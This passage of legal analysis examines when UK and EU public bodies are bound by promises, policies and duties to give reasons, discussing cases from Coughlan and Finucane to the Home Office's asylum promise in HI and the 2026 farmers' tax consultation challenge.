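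He was more willing to enforce promises about procedure. A body that has clearly promised to consult before changing a policy, or has an established practice of doing so, must normally consult. His reasoning, which resembles Lord Fraser's in *Ng Yuen Shiu*, is that the body itself has judged consultation to be compatible with making policy.

Laws also recognised an intermediate case, in which a body has made no promise but its past conduct has had a "pressing and focussed" effect on a small group. If those people have good reason to think that a policy will continue to benefit them for some time, fairness may require the body to give them notice or consult them, to soften the effect of the change. He thought such cases would be exceptional. The solicitors might have had a better argument if the new rates had forced them to keep acting for clients they had taken on at the old ones, but they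 could have stopped acting for those clients.

Lord Justice Sedley agreed with the result but saw the law a little differently. Drummond (2008) reports in *Clarifying the reach of legitimate expectation* that Sedley thought people could expect a body to apply its current policy to them fairly, and not to change it in a way that unfairly defeated their reliance on it. He did not think they could expect the policy itself to stay the same. Drummond suspects the two judges were closer than they appeared, because Laws would let a body override even a specific undertaking if that was proportionate.

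A settled practice can take the place of an express promise, as the unions at GCHQ established in principle even though they lost. But the practice has to amount to a commitment, and years of leniency by an official do not necessarily amount to one. The taxpayers in the IR20 case also relied on the Revenue's practice, but they could not show, as the Supreme Court required, that it was so clear, widespread and well known that it carried a commitment to people like them.

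Sedley's point about current policies now rests on a principle separate from legitimate expectation. A public body must follow its published policy until it changes it, unless it has a good reason to make an exception. In *Lumba* (2011), the Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences while it considered whether to deport them, but officials secretly followed a different policy and detained almost all of them. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful, partly because a prisoner cannot argue against criteria that officials have kept from him. The same principle protected the visa applicant in *Mandalia*, even though he had never heard of the policy that the Home Office failed to apply to him.

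This principle is wider than legitimate expectation, because the claimant does not have to show that anyone promised anything, or even that he knew about the policy, but it is also narrower, because the body can replace the policy whenever it likes. If the Home Office had announced that it would no longer ask visa applicants for missing documents, people who applied after that date could not have complained that it wasn't following the old policy. To hold it to that policy, they would have needed the kind of specific undertaking that Laws described.

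Some cases fit both descriptions. In *Khan*, decided in the 1980s, the Home Office published criteria for bringing children into the country for adoption. A man who met them applied, but the department refused him because of a further criterion it had never announced, and he won his case. Laws treated the published criteria as an undertaking to people in the man's position, but a judge today could instead say that the department had failed to follow its own policy.

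### The farmers and the tax consultation framework

In May 2026 two High Court judges applied this law to a document containing many commitments, in *George Martin & Ors (R, on the Application of) v The Chancellor* (2026). The case arose from the Budget of 30 October 2024. At the time, the owners of farms and family businesses could pass on qualifying property of any value free of inheritance tax. The Chancellor of the Exchequer announced that from April 2026 full relief would be capped at £1 million, with 50% relief above the cap. The government later raised the cap to £2.5 million. On the day of the Budget, the Treasury also said it would hold a technical consultation on how the cap would apply to property in trusts. The consultation opened in February 2025 and did not cover whether there should be a cap.

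George Martin runs a 1,000-acre arable farm in Cambridgeshire that belongs to his father Thomas, who was 74. Thomas had made no plans for his estate because he relied on the tax relief, and he said his heirs would have to sell land to pay the tax. Father and son sued together with an association of farmers and business owners. They argued that the government had promised to consult on changes of this kind, but they did not challenge the cap itself. They accepted that they had not relied on the promise to consult to their detriment, but the law does not require such reliance.

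They based the promise on three documents. In the foreword to a 2010 policy paper, a Treasury minister wrote that consultation on policy design and scrutiny of draft laws should be the "cornerstone" of a new approach to tax. A 2017 paper repeated the government's commitment to the same principles. The most specific was the UK government's *Tax Consultation Framework* (2011). Paragraph 3 lists things the government will do "where possible", one of which is to "carry out at least one formal, written, public consultation in areas of significant reform".

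Lady Justice Whipple, with whom Mr Justice Fordham agreed, held that the government had done what it said it would. It had committed itself to at least one consultation without saying how broad it would be, and the consultation on trusts met that commitment. This is the least convincing part of her reasoning, because in the same list the government undertook to engage people "at each key stage" of developing a policy, and it defined the earliest stage as setting objectives and identifying options. A farmer who read that would probably expect to be asked about the cap.

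The judge's other reasons depended on the qualifiers. The claimants' barrister, Aparna Nathan, argued that "where possible" referred only to the exceptions listed later in the document. The judge read it as a general qualification and held that the government decides what is possible. A footnote to the same sentence supports the judge's reading. It already makes the list subject to those exceptions, so "where possible" would add nothing if Nathan were right.

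The judge drew the same conclusion from the government's statement that it would consult "where it can". That statement supports her conclusion less than she suggested, because in the framework it concerns measures to prevent tax avoidance or otherwise protect revenue. She also noted that the government had undertaken to make clear, whenever it consulted, "what is already decided". She inferred that it had never meant to consult on matters it had already decided. Ministers had decided on the cap before the Budget.

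The first exception in paragraph 8 is for "straightforward rates, allowances and threshold changes, or other minor measures", on which the government does not usually consult. Nathan argued that this covered only minor changes, and the word "other" gives her some support. The judge replied that a rise in the basic rate of income tax would be a straightforward rate change but hardly minor. She held that the exception covered the farmers' case because capping an unlimited relief was straightforward, "at least in tax policy terms".

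Under the same paragraph, the government may also take a different approach if consulting could put revenue at risk. Oliver Haydon, a Treasury official, gave evidence that this was one reason it did not consult. If ministers had announced that they were considering a cap, people could have given away farms and businesses before it took effect, and the wealthiest would have found this easiest. Officials call this forestalling. He added that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body that forecasts the public finances, would not have counted the extra revenue if the government had only been considering the policy.

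Paragraph 9 and the rest of paragraph 8 left the government free not to consult even where no exception applied. In paragraph 8, it undertook to explain its reasons in "other circumstances" where it decided not to consult, so it had plainly kept the right to make that decision. In paragraph 9, it said that "There will be times when it will be necessary to deviate from this Framework" and committed to being as open as possible about why. Nathan said that the court therefore had to be satisfied that a deviation was necessary, but the judge held that this too was for the government to decide.

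With these qualifications, the government had said only that it would consult when it thought consultation possible and worthwhile. Its undertaking to explain a decision not to consult was much firmer. But the farmers wanted a consultation, so the judges did not have to decide whether anyone could enforce the undertaking to explain by itself.

The claim that the government had not followed its own policy failed for the same reason. It depended on there being a policy of consulting on the merits of tax changes like this one, and the documents did not contain one. Hedged wording therefore defeats a claim based on the *Lumba* principle as easily as one based on a promise.

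Lady Justice Whipple called the commitments "essentially political" because they were politicians' statements about how they meant to govern, enforceable through politics. She thought it unsurprising that the documents contained no binding promise. A government may need to raise money too quickly to consult, or may have won an election on a policy, which would make it pointless to consult on the policy's merits.

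Lady Justice Whipple used the word "political" to describe commitments that are too qualified to bind. As Talalay points out in *Farmers, tax relief, and the separation of powers*, the court did not decide whether tax policy is too political for judges to consider. In the 2008 case *Wheeler*, about a referendum on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, judges had said that even a clear promise to hold one would be a matter for politics, not the courts. Lady Justice Whipple left open whether the same was true of a clear promise to consult on tax, so a firmer document might have led to a different answer.

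The farmers would have lost anyway, because they had three months from the Budget to bring their claim and took almost seven. The court also held that the Budget process belongs to Parliament, and that a ruling against the consultation would cast doubt on the resulting law. Neither problem would necessarily arise if a regulator or a local council broke a promise to consult, so the court's reading of the qualifiers is likely to affect more cases than the rest of the judgment.

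### Whether the test encourages hedging

If people can enforce these commitments only through politics, it matters what political means they have. The framework's means, set out in paragraph 10, was the Tax Professionals Forum, a group of tax specialists who met ministers regularly and reported on how well the government was keeping to the framework. In one report, the forum praised several consultations that had followed the framework's stages, including those on the test for tax residence and the taxation of non-domiciled residents. According to Haydon, the government responded publicly to the forum's reports.

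On 12 June 2025, sixteen days after the farmers lodged their claim, the UK government disbanded the forum and replaced the framework with its *Tax Policy Making Principles* (2025). It now undertakes to consult "where it deems it necessary to do so". The list of changes on which it might not consult is expressly incomplete, and includes any that carry a significant risk of forestalling. Without mentioning the lawsuit, the government explained that it needed to act quickly and that tax professionals found it hard to answer many consultations at once.

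Michael Kerry predicted this kind of retreat in 1986. If only clear and unqualified promises bind, a cautious official will qualify everything. In *Grantchester*, Mrs Justice Lieven had a similar worry that if judges enforced remarks from informal meetings too readily, officials would find it even harder to have open and honest conversations with the public.

The tax documents are weak evidence for this prediction. The timing fits, but the government gave other reasons for the change, and it had hedged heavily in 2011, when nobody was suing it over the framework. Governments also cannot know what the public finances will look like in five years, which gives them good reason to qualify their commitments regardless of the courts, so the law is at most an additional reason.

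Defenders of the doctrine can reply that hedging at least shows readers what an authority has not promised, and some qualifiers do this. A farmer's accountant who reads that the government may not consult where there is a risk of forestalling can work out that a cap on inheritance tax relief might come without warning. "Where possible" is much less useful, because readers cannot tell what the government will consider possible. The 2025 wording gives them less to hope for, but it makes it clearer that the government will decide.

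The reply also depends on people reading the qualifiers. The 2010 paper described a "strong commitment to consultation", and more people are likely to read a minister's foreword than the exceptions in paragraph 8 of a later document. A public body can then gain goodwill by sounding committed while its lawyers rely on the exceptions. Courts allow this when they read a document as a whole and put the burden of proof on the claimant. That is reasonable when the readers are tax advisers, but less so when a council writes to homeless families. Judges can distinguish these cases to some extent, if they are willing, by asking what the actual audience would have understood.

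Officials can hedge most freely when all they want is approval, but they usually have to say something definite when they need people to do something. The Home Office could not have filled FD's electronic visa with qualifications, because employers, landlords and airlines have to act on it. The patients at Newcourt are unlikely to have moved out if they had been promised a home for life only "where possible".

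## When a public body may break its promise

A claimant who proves that a public body made a clear promise can still lose if the body justifies breaking it. In *Coughlan*, the Court of Appeal said that judges should weigh fairness to the claimant against the public interest, but it said much less about which reasons are good enough and who must provide evidence for them. Judges have since worked on both questions, and several claimants with very clear promises have lost.

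### Mistakes and macro-political decisions

The Court of Appeal returned to the subject shortly after *Coughlan*, in *Begbie*, reported in 2000. The government elected in 1997 had ended the assisted places scheme, under which the state helped to pay some children's private school fees. According to the case digest *Regina v Department for Education and Employment ex parte Begbie*, the claimant lost the support she had received under the scheme. She tried to hold the Education Secretary to a promise that pupils already receiving help would keep it, but her claim failed.

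One of her problems was that an official letter had described the policy wrongly. Lord Justice Peter Gibson thought that a court should be slow to hold a public authority permanently to a mistake, though he did not say that it never could. This seems sensible, because an authority that misstates its policy has not chosen to commit itself to anything. But the email to FD was also a mistake, and the High Court still protected him. He had left the country before anyone corrected it. An authority is in a much better position if it corrects its error before somebody acts on it.

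In the same case, Lord Justice Laws thought that Lord Woolf's categories overlapped, and that how closely a court reviewed a departure from a promise would depend on the facts. In a passage that the UK Supreme Court quoted in *Finucane* (2019), he said that courts should supervise a decision less closely the more it lies in "what may inelegantly be called the macro-political field".

A macro-political decision concerns broad public policy, such as whether the state should pay for private schooling. Governments change these policies because they have a different view of the public interest, often after an election. Laws thought courts should more readily let the new policy override expectations created by the old one. He distinguished *Coughlan* mainly because the health authority had made its promise to so few people.

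### What the authority has to prove

Laws suggested a more definite test in *Nadarajah* (2005), an immigration case. A public body may break its promise only if the law requires it to, or if doing so is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim in the public interest. The court ultimately decides what is proportionate. Laws said he did not need to settle the point to decide the case, so his test did not bind other judges, but several have since used it.

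The choice of test matters in practice if, for example, a health authority wants to close a home to save money. The authority would probably win on Wednesbury review. A judge who applies proportionality can also ask how much the closure would save, whether the authority could find the money without breaking a promise, and whether the saving justifies what the residents would lose.

According to Laws, a departure is harder to justify if the promise was unambiguous, if the authority made it to an individual or a specific group, or if someone relied on it to their detriment. It is easier to justify if the decision raises broad policy questions. He called these "pointers not rules" and accepted that nobody could measure the balance exactly.

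ICLR's law report *Paponette and others v Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago* (2010) describes a group of taxi operators in Port-of-Spain, the country's capital, who agreed to move to a competitor's site because the government gave them assurances about who would control and manage it. The government then gave control and management to the competitor, and offered the court no evidence of its reasons.

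The Privy Council refused to supply a reason on the public body's behalf. According to WLR Daily's summary of the case (2010), a court cannot infer "from the bare fact" that a body broke its promise that it must have had an overriding public interest in doing so. The claimant must prove the promise, and also the reliance if he wants to use it to strengthen his case. The authority must then identify and prove the public interest that it says justified breaking the promise.

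This division of work is fair because the authority knows why it changed its mind and the claimant usually does not. It also penalises an authority that forgot its promise, because the authority will have no record of weighing the promise against anything.

### Promises that governments lawfully broke

Governments that do produce evidence of a serious public reason have succeeded in court, even against people who stood to lose a lot of money. In early 2009 the Colonial Life Insurance Company of Trinidad and Tobago (CLICO) was in danger of collapse. Its parent group owned assets worth more than 70% of the country's annual output, according to the Privy Council's *The United Policyholders Group and others v The Attorney General* (2016). To prevent a run, the central bank took control of the company, and ministers and officials assured policyholders that their money was safe. A full-page newspaper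 advertisement in CLICO's name said that the government and the central bank guaranteed all policyholders' funds. The central bank asked people not to withdraw their money early.

By the time a new government came to power in May 2010, the rescue had cost about 7.3 billion Trinidad and Tobago dollars. The new government promised to honour traditional insurance policies, but it offered holders of CLICO's short-term, high-interest policies only up to 75,000 dollars at first and anything above that over 20 years, without interest. It improved this offer in 2011, but a group of policyholders still went to court for the full amount. The first judge ordered the government to make sure they got it.

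The Privy Council ruled against them. Tomlinson (2017), in *The Narrow Approach to Substantive Legitimate Expectations*, explains that the judges accepted that the assurances had created a legitimate expectation. The cost to the economy was irrelevant to that question, but it was the main reason the government could depart from its assurances. The new government had also considered the assurances properly before abandoning them.

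The policyholders' case was closer to Coughlan than the result suggests. The old government had given its assurances for its own purpose, and people who left their money in CLICO did what the central bank had asked. The big difference was scale. About 25,000 people had invested in these products, while eight had moved to Mardon House, and the government had to find the money during a financial crisis.

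Lord Carnwath agreed with the result but gave his own account of the law. He noted that the court in *Coughlan* had discussed the subject very broadly but decided something quite narrow, and he thought recent authority favoured the narrow reading. On this reading, a court will enforce a clear promise that an authority made for its own purposes to a defined person or group, if they did something in return or acted on the promise to their detriment. The authority may still break the promise if it shows good reasons that the court finds proportionate. Tomlinson considers this approach pragmatic and justified, but the other judges did not need it to decide the case.

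The Supreme Court then considered a British government promise in *Finucane*. In February 1989 gunmen shot the solicitor Patrick Finucane dead in front of his wife and children at their home in Belfast. Evidence later emerged that people working for the state had been involved. In 2004 a retired Canadian judge recommended a public inquiry, and the government promised to hold one. Years of argument about its form followed, because Finucane's widow, Geraldine, objected to a new law that let ministers restrict what an inquiry could disclose.

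The government that took office in 2010 had a general policy against long and expensive inquiries into Northern Ireland's past. It said it would consult on whether to hold this one, and listed six factors it would consider, including the 2004 commitment, the delay and the likely cost. Two days before ministers decided, Sir Jeremy Heywood, a senior civil servant, wrote in an email that he could not really think of any argument against a proper inquiry, though he later moderated this view. Ministers chose a quicker review of the documents, without oral hearings.

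Mrs Finucane easily proved the promise, which Lord Kerr called unequivocal in the leading judgment. But he said that when political issues overtake a government's promise, it will be difficult to enforce if the government departs from it in good faith and on genuine policy grounds. Mrs Finucane argued that the consultation had been a sham with a fixed outcome. The judges found no adequate evidence of this, and her legitimate expectation claim failed.

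This does not obviously fit with *Paponette*. In its press summary, the UK Supreme Court said that Mrs Finucane had not shown bad faith or a lack of genuine policy grounds, as if she had to disprove the government's justification. The facts partly explain the difference, because the British government had put its reasons on record, and it is reasonable to expect someone who calls them false to prove it.

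Even so, a government can have genuine policy grounds for a disproportionate decision. The Northern Ireland Secretary had identified a statutory inquiry with controls on time and cost as a viable option. Lord Kerr did not ask whether such an inquiry would have met the government's concerns, though Laws's test in *Nadarajah* would lead a judge to ask that sort of question.

In *The Supreme Court's judgment in Finucane*, a post on his blog Public Law for Everyone, the legal scholar Mark Elliott defends the outcome but finds the reasoning unclear. A promise of an inquiry looks like a promise of a procedure, and Lord Kerr described it that way. But a public inquiry can be so long, costly and politically sensitive that a court that insists on one is also making policy. Elliott therefore thinks Lord Kerr was right to treat the case much as courts treat promises of a benefit.

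Elliott is more troubled by Lord Kerr's statement that an authority can depart from a promise only if doing so is fair. In a second Public Law for Everyone post, he points out that the Supreme Court had said in *Gallaher* the year before that substantive unfairness is not a separate legal test. With a proportionality test, judges at least have familiar questions to ask.

Mrs Finucane succeeded on a different ground. The court declared that the state had still not investigated the killing in the way the European Convention on Human Rights requires, but left the state to decide what form the investigation should take. In September 2024 a later government announced a public inquiry.

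The High Court's *EBA v Secretary of State for Defence* (2026) contains a more careful analysis of proportionality, though the case did not depend on it. In July 2025 the government closed, without notice, its scheme for relocating Afghans who had worked with British forces. The claimant said the Taliban had murdered his son, who had served in an Afghan special forces unit, and were threatening the rest of the family. He claimed a legitimate expectation of notice, so that he could have applied in time. His claim failed because nobody had promised notice and the government's practice was too inconsistent to amount to a promise.

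Lord Justice Males also considered what would have happened if there had been a promise. He said that the court must decide for itself whether a departure is justified, not just whether the government's view was rational. The scheme already had a large backlog, and officials had rejected between 90% and 95% of recent applicants. Notice would have set off a rush of last-minute applications, most of them probably ineligible, and delayed help for people in danger who had already applied.

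Males therefore held that closure without notice would have been proportionate. He called the government's aim macro-political, but also checked that the lack of notice served it. The claimant's barrister had suggested giving just a few days' notice, and Males explained why even that could have caused a rush.

### Whether the claimant must have relied on the promise

Lord Carnwath's narrow reading would have excluded people who had neither relied on a promise nor given anything in return for it. Judges had disagreed for years about whether claimants had to show reliance. In a 1993 case about horse-racing fixtures, the High Court held that a claimant who said it was too late for the Jockey Club to change its policy had to prove detrimental reliance. The House of Lords said in *Bancoult* (2008) that reliance was relevant but not essential.

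Lord Kerr took the *Bancoult* view in *Finucane*. He reasoned that if the law protects promises for the sake of good administration, authorities should not be free to break them "at whim" whenever the people affected cannot show a tangible disadvantage. Joanna Bell, whom Elliott quotes, had pointed out that not everyone who receives a promise can afford to act on it. A reliance requirement would tend to protect a patient who could sell her flat before moving into a promised home, but not a patient who had nothing to sell.

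In the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal, Mr Justice Deeny had argued the other way. He thought it would be unconstitutional for courts to hold a new government to its predecessor's statement unless a defined group had acted on it to their detriment. But judges can respect voters' right to change government policy by reviewing macro-political decisions lightly, as they did in *Finucane*, and still protect someone who was given a promise that had nothing to do with an election.

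Lord Carnwath said in *Finucane* that he was now inclined to prefer the *Bancoult* view. Neither he nor Lord Kerr had to decide the point, but the Upper Tribunal treated it as settled in *HI*. A legitimate expectation can therefore arise without reliance, but reliance helps to show that a departure would be unfair. Lord Justice Gibson said in *Begbie* that courts only exceptionally find a departure unfair when nobody has relied on the promise to their detriment.

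### HI and the promise of asylum

*HI* is a good example of how these rules work together, because the Home Office had to disclose much of what its officials wrote to each other. HI is a Palestinian Muslim with Israeli citizenship who has lived in Britain since he was one or two, apart from 14 months in his teens. In 2019 he claimed asylum, saying Israel would persecute him for his political opinions. The Home Office refused his claim in 2022. He appealed and sent evidence about conditions in Israel and his history of depression and attempted suicide. The Home Office twice got more time to review this evidence and still missed the deadline. The tribunal scheduled the appeal hearing for 12 March 2024.

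On 11 March a presenting officer, who represents the Home Office at hearings, and a senior caseworker concluded that HI was likely to win. Just before noon, the officer emailed the tribunal and HI's solicitors that the department wished to grant him refugee status and was withdrawing its refusal. In a letter sent the same day, the department said more cautiously that it anticipated granting status, subject to further checks, and would make a new decision if it did not. HI's solicitors worried that this was not a guarantee, so they telephoned the officer, who assured them that the department was happy to grant status subject to security checks. That afternoon a judge treated the appeal as withdrawn and noted that there was no reason to think the department was being disingenuous.

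In an internal note on 14 March, some officials told the minister that HI had a "recognised legitimate expectation" of refugee status and warned that going back on the decision carried significant risks. By then, national press coverage of the case had caused concern in government. The tribunal made no finding on whether this led to the change of mind.

In April Rachel Bickerton, the head of asylum decisions policy, wrote that it was a "very weak claim" and asked whether officials could look for a way to refuse it. The Home Office refused the claim on 23 May, in a decision that did not mention its earlier promise.

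HI began judicial review proceedings in August, and the Home Office withdrew that refusal. In September it issued another with the same reasoning and some new paragraphs about the promise, in which it said the March decision had been wrong but gave no details. When the case came to court in April 2025, the Home Office needed an adjournment to produce a witness statement explaining why it had changed its mind.

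The tribunal worked through four steps. HI had to prove that the Home Office had made him a clear promise, what the promise covered, and that he was entitled to rely on it. The Home Office then had to show that breaking the promise was fair and proportionate.

At the first step, the Home Office argued that a presenting officer had no authority to decide an asylum claim. The judges replied that in tribunal proceedings the officer legally speaks as the Home Secretary, and that the system would be unworkable if everyone had to check an official's authority before believing an email. They also found the promise clear, because although the letter alone might have been too hedged, HI's solicitors had asked what it meant and received a plain answer.

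Finally, the Home Office argued that the March decision was so clearly mistaken as to be irrational. The judges rejected this. The two officials had weighed a large amount of evidence, including an unchallenged psychiatrist's report, and reached a view that was reasonably open to them. Neither the evidence nor government policy had changed since. Bickerton had first called the decision weak, and the Home Office had exaggerated this into irrationality without showing why.

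The Home Office also relied on its duty to grant asylum only to people who qualify, but its own officials had decided that HI qualified. The Home Office claimed that he had lost nothing because he was never entitled to asylum. The judges called this argument circular.

The only remaining reason was that one set of officials disagreed with another, which the tribunal held is unlikely to justify breaking such a promise. In a department as large as the Home Office, someone would usually have decided a difficult case differently. The department has two established ways to withdraw a refusal before a hearing, one to reconsider the claim and the other to grant it. If it had said that it only wanted to reconsider, HI's solicitors would have had a stronger case for continuing the appeal. If it could announce a grant and then reconsider anyway, the distinction would be meaningless, and neither the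 tribunal nor the person appealing could trust what it told them.

This also limits the excuse of mistake. The tribunal accepted that a "clear and obvious mistake" could justify breaking a promise. That would cover a letter that misstates a policy, but not a judgment on difficult evidence that a colleague finds unconvincing.

HI's case was stronger because he had relied on the promise. He gave up the chance to argue that the appeal should go ahead, and he would very probably have won the appeal, because the presenting officer had instructions to concede.

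The tribunal contrasted his position with the kind of macro-political case that Mrs Finucane had lost. The promise in his case concerned one person, and keeping it did not require the government to change any policy. Lord Kerr treated the promise in *Finucane* as a statement to the world at large, and keeping it would have required an expensive inquiry that ministers had been elected to avoid.

The number of people affected explains less of this than it seems to, because the government had also made its promise to Mrs Finucane personally, about her own husband. The type of decision is a better explanation. Judges decide every day whether someone is a refugee, but they do not usually decide how a government should deal with the history of a conflict. A judge would have decided HI's case the next morning if the Home Office had not stopped the hearing.

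The Home Office still has a point, because if HI did not meet the legal definition of a refugee, the ruling gave him a status that Parliament meant for other people. But the department had the chance to argue before an independent judge that he was not a refugee, and it chose to call off the hearing.

### What a court can order

Quashing a decision may achieve very little for the victim of a broken promise, because the body can then decide again. The Home Office had already done this to HI, withdrawing its first refusal when he sued and reaching the same answer a month later with some reasons added. Quashing is more useful to someone like Coughlan, who only needed the closure stopped so that she could stay where she was.

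A court can go further and tell the body how to treat the promise when it reconsiders. In *Bibi* (2001), the London borough of Newham had promised homeless families secure homes within 18 months because it wrongly believed the law required this. When it discovered its error, it stopped treating the promise as relevant. The first judge held that Newham had to provide the homes. The Court of Appeal held only that Newham had to reconsider the families' applications on the basis that they had a legitimate expectation of a secure home. If the borough still decided against them, it would have to give reasons that a court could examine.

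The council in *Bibi* had acted unlawfully by ignoring its promise, but it had too few homes for everyone who needed one. An order to house these families would have made others on the waiting list wait longer, and the judges thought the council should decide whether to do that.

The strongest remedy is an order to deliver what the body promised. Tomlinson wrote in 2017 that such orders are so rare that scholars have very likely written more works about the doctrine's dangers than judges have made orders. HI obtained one after he had passed the security checks, which were the only condition. The tribunal quashed the second refusal and ordered the Home Office to recognise him as a refugee and give him leave to remain.

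The Home Office asked the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal, arguing that a court cannot award refugee status to make up for unfair treatment, because only someone who objectively meets the definition of a refugee can receive it. Lady Justice Andrews refused permission on 16 December 2025. According to Maggs and Talbot in *R (HI) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, written for the barristers' chambers that represented HI, she answered that the tribunal had only required the Home Office to carry out its own officials' March 2024 decision that HI qualified for refugee status, and had not awarded that status as compensation for unfairness.

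*HI* is therefore a narrower precedent than the order suggests. The Home Office would have had a much better argument for reconsideration if the officials had promised asylum without first assessing his claim, or if keeping the promise had meant taking something from another person in the queue, as in Newham.

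## European law: reasons for a change and assurances that bind

Eight months into HI's lawsuit, the Home Office asked for more time to produce a witness statement explaining why it had changed its mind. An EU institution that waited so long might have lost on that ground alone, because EU law requires its institutions to give reasons with their decisions, whether or not they have promised anything. A separate EU principle protects people who relied on an official assurance, but its conditions are harder to meet.

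### The duty to state reasons

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires EU legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the same duty in the right to good administration. The duty applies to the EU's own institutions and agencies, above all the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces the competition rules. It does not apply to private companies, so signing the EU's code of practice for AI would not bring an AI developer under Article 296.

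The European Union's highest court, the European Court of Justice, restated the requirements for a sufficient statement of reasons in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2021), a dispute involving a federation of public service unions that is usually called *EPSU*. The institution must disclose its reasoning clearly and unequivocally, so that the people affected can find out why it acted and a court can review the decision. It does not have to discuss every relevant fact and point of law. Under the Court's earlier judgment in *Elf Aquitaine SA v European Commission* (2011), the reasoning must also be free of contradictions that would stop a reader from understanding it.

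How much detail an institution must give when it explains a measure depends on the measure, the kind of reasons and the interest that people have in an explanation. A regulation that applies to everybody usually needs only a general account of the situation and the aims. A company fined by the Commission can expect an explanation of why that company in particular is liable. An institution can also say less to people who already know the background.

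Judges treat whether a public body gave reasons and whether those reasons were correct as separate questions. In 1992 the Commission approved German rules prohibiting pentachlorophenol, a toxic wood preservative. It described the rules in general terms and said they were compatible with the treaty. The European Court of Justice annulled the approval in 1994 because the Commission had not explained which facts and legal considerations led it to that conclusion. The court did not find anything wrong with prohibiting the chemical. Later that year the Commission approved the German rules again, with a fuller explanation.

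Courts annul decisions given without reasons, even though the institution can take the same decision again, because without reasons nobody can tell whether the decision was lawful. This matters most where judges leave an institution a wide choice, because they will not redo its assessment and can only check how it was made. In a 1991 case, the Technical University of Munich wanted to import an electron microscope free of customs duty, but the Commission decided, on the advice of a group of experts, that the microscope did not qualify. The European Court of Justice held the decision invalid because the group lacked people with the right expertise, the university had no chance to comment, and the Commission had just copied its reasoning from an earlier decision.

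The duty also applies to agencies that make many similar decisions. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, collects contributions from banks for a rescue fund. In 2021 the Court of Justice annulled the board's decision on what one German bank owed for 2017 because the reasoning was inadequate, as the board acknowledged in a statement. In January 2024 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the 2021 charges of two Austrian banks and a French one on the same ground, according to Agence Europe's *General Court of EU annuls three decisions on bank contributions* (2024). A bank that wins on this ground may still owe the same amount once the board has explained its calculation properly.

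### Reasons that come too late

The board lost again on 29 January 2026, this time to a member of its own staff. Oliver Mader, a lawyer who specialises in EU staff disputes, describes the case, *PB v SRB*, in Union Syndicale's *Staff Matters* (2026), a trade union newsletter. PB was a temporary employee who hoped for reclassification to a higher grade. The board's chair left him off the list of proposed names, a joint committee voted three to two against recommending him, and the board published a final list without him. He obtained some of the documents and made an internal complaint, which the board rejected. The board never said whether his merits were lower than those of the colleagues it had reclassified or, if they were equal, how it had chosen between them.

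The General Court allowed the board to add its reasons during the lawsuit because it thought PB could have inferred from the committee's opinion that his merits were the problem. The Court of Justice disagreed and annulled the decision. An institution cannot supply reasons in court if it originally gave none, or if those it gave were contradictory, unintelligible or too incomplete to follow.

If the reasons were merely inadequate, the institution may add to them only in exceptional cases. The Court's example was a recruitment competition with so many candidates that the institution could not practically explain each result in time. Even then, the judges must make sure the other side has a real chance to respond to the new explanation.

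PB's appeal illustrates the problem with giving reasons late. According to the European Court of Justice's notice of the appeal, he complained that the board had admitted at the hearing that it looked only at each person's most recent appraisal report. He might have had a good argument against that method, but he could not have made it in his internal complaint if nobody had told him the board used it.

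Mader points out that the General Court's approach could have encouraged officials not to give their reasons early, since they could still present them in court. He expects the ruling to apply wherever EU bodies have wide discretion, which seems likely because the judges relied on general principles rather than anything specific to staff promotions. The ruling is stricter than the Privy Council's in *Paponette*, where the government lost because it gave the court no evidence of its reasons. An EU institution can lose even if it presents good reasons in court.

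### Explaining a change of course

A European institution can give brief reasons for a decision that follows its established practice. The Court of Justice established this in 1975 in *Papiers peints*, a case about an association of Belgian wallpaper manufacturers. In 1962 the association had told the Commission about its arrangements. Years later the Commission received complaints from a group of German manufacturers, the Brussels trader Jean-Marie Pex and the retail company G.B. Entreprises, all listed in its 1974 decision against the association.

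EU competition law applied to the arrangements only if they could affect trade between member states, and they concerned the Belgian market. The Court held that the Commission had not explained the effect on trade well enough. The Commission may summarise its reasons, for example by referring to earlier decisions, when a decision follows a well-established line of decisions, but it must explain its reasoning more fully when the decision goes appreciably further than the earlier ones.

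*Elf Aquitaine* applied this rule to a company that the Commission had treated differently shortly before. In 2005 the Commission fined several companies, including Atofina, for a cartel in monochloroacetic acid, an industrial chemical. It held Atofina's parent, Elf Aquitaine, jointly liable for a fine of €45 million, presuming that Elf controlled Atofina because Elf owned 98% of its shares. In a December 2003 decision on another cartel, the Commission had not held Elf liable for Atofina's conduct, although the links between the two companies appear to have been the same.

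A parent company can rebut the presumption of control by showing that its subsidiary ran its own business. Elf tried to do so by arguing that it was only a holding company, that Atofina signed contracts without asking it and was financially independent, and that outsiders saw the two as distinct. The Commission replied that these were mere assertions and that the documents Elf had sent gave only general information. The General Court thought this reply was brief but good enough.

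The Court of Justice called the reply a "repetitive and by no means detailed series of bald assertions and denials". Nobody could tell from it whether Elf's evidence had failed to convince the Commission, or whether the Commission thought no evidence could outweigh a 98% shareholding. If it thought the latter, the presumption would have been impossible to rebut, and Elf would have had a strong argument against the decision. The Court annulled the decision as far as it concerned Elf.

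During the case, the Commission said it had started using the presumption more systematically in about 2002 or 2003, but it could not point to any document announcing this. The judges gave the change as one reason, along with the higher fine and the late warning to Elf, why the Commission had to answer Elf's evidence in detail. They did not require a separate justification for the new approach, of the kind required under US law. *The Court Of Justice Of The EU Reminds The Commission* (2011), by the law firm Stibbe, goes a little too far in presenting the ruling as criticism of the Commission for failing to explain the change.

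Nor did they suggest that Elf could expect the Commission to keep letting it off. The Commission remained free to hold parent companies liable more often. A company in Elf's position is entitled to an explanation that it can challenge, and a court will sometimes cancel its fine if the explanation is missing, but the company cannot hold the Commission to the old policy.

### When published guidelines bind

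When an institution publishes guidelines, it says how it will behave in future, and EU courts give that more weight than its past decisions. The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), about a cartel in pipes for district heating. In 1998, after the cartel had ended, the Commission published guidelines on how it sets fines and used them to fine the members. Several companies argued that this was retroactive and that they had been entitled to expect the lower fines of earlier years.

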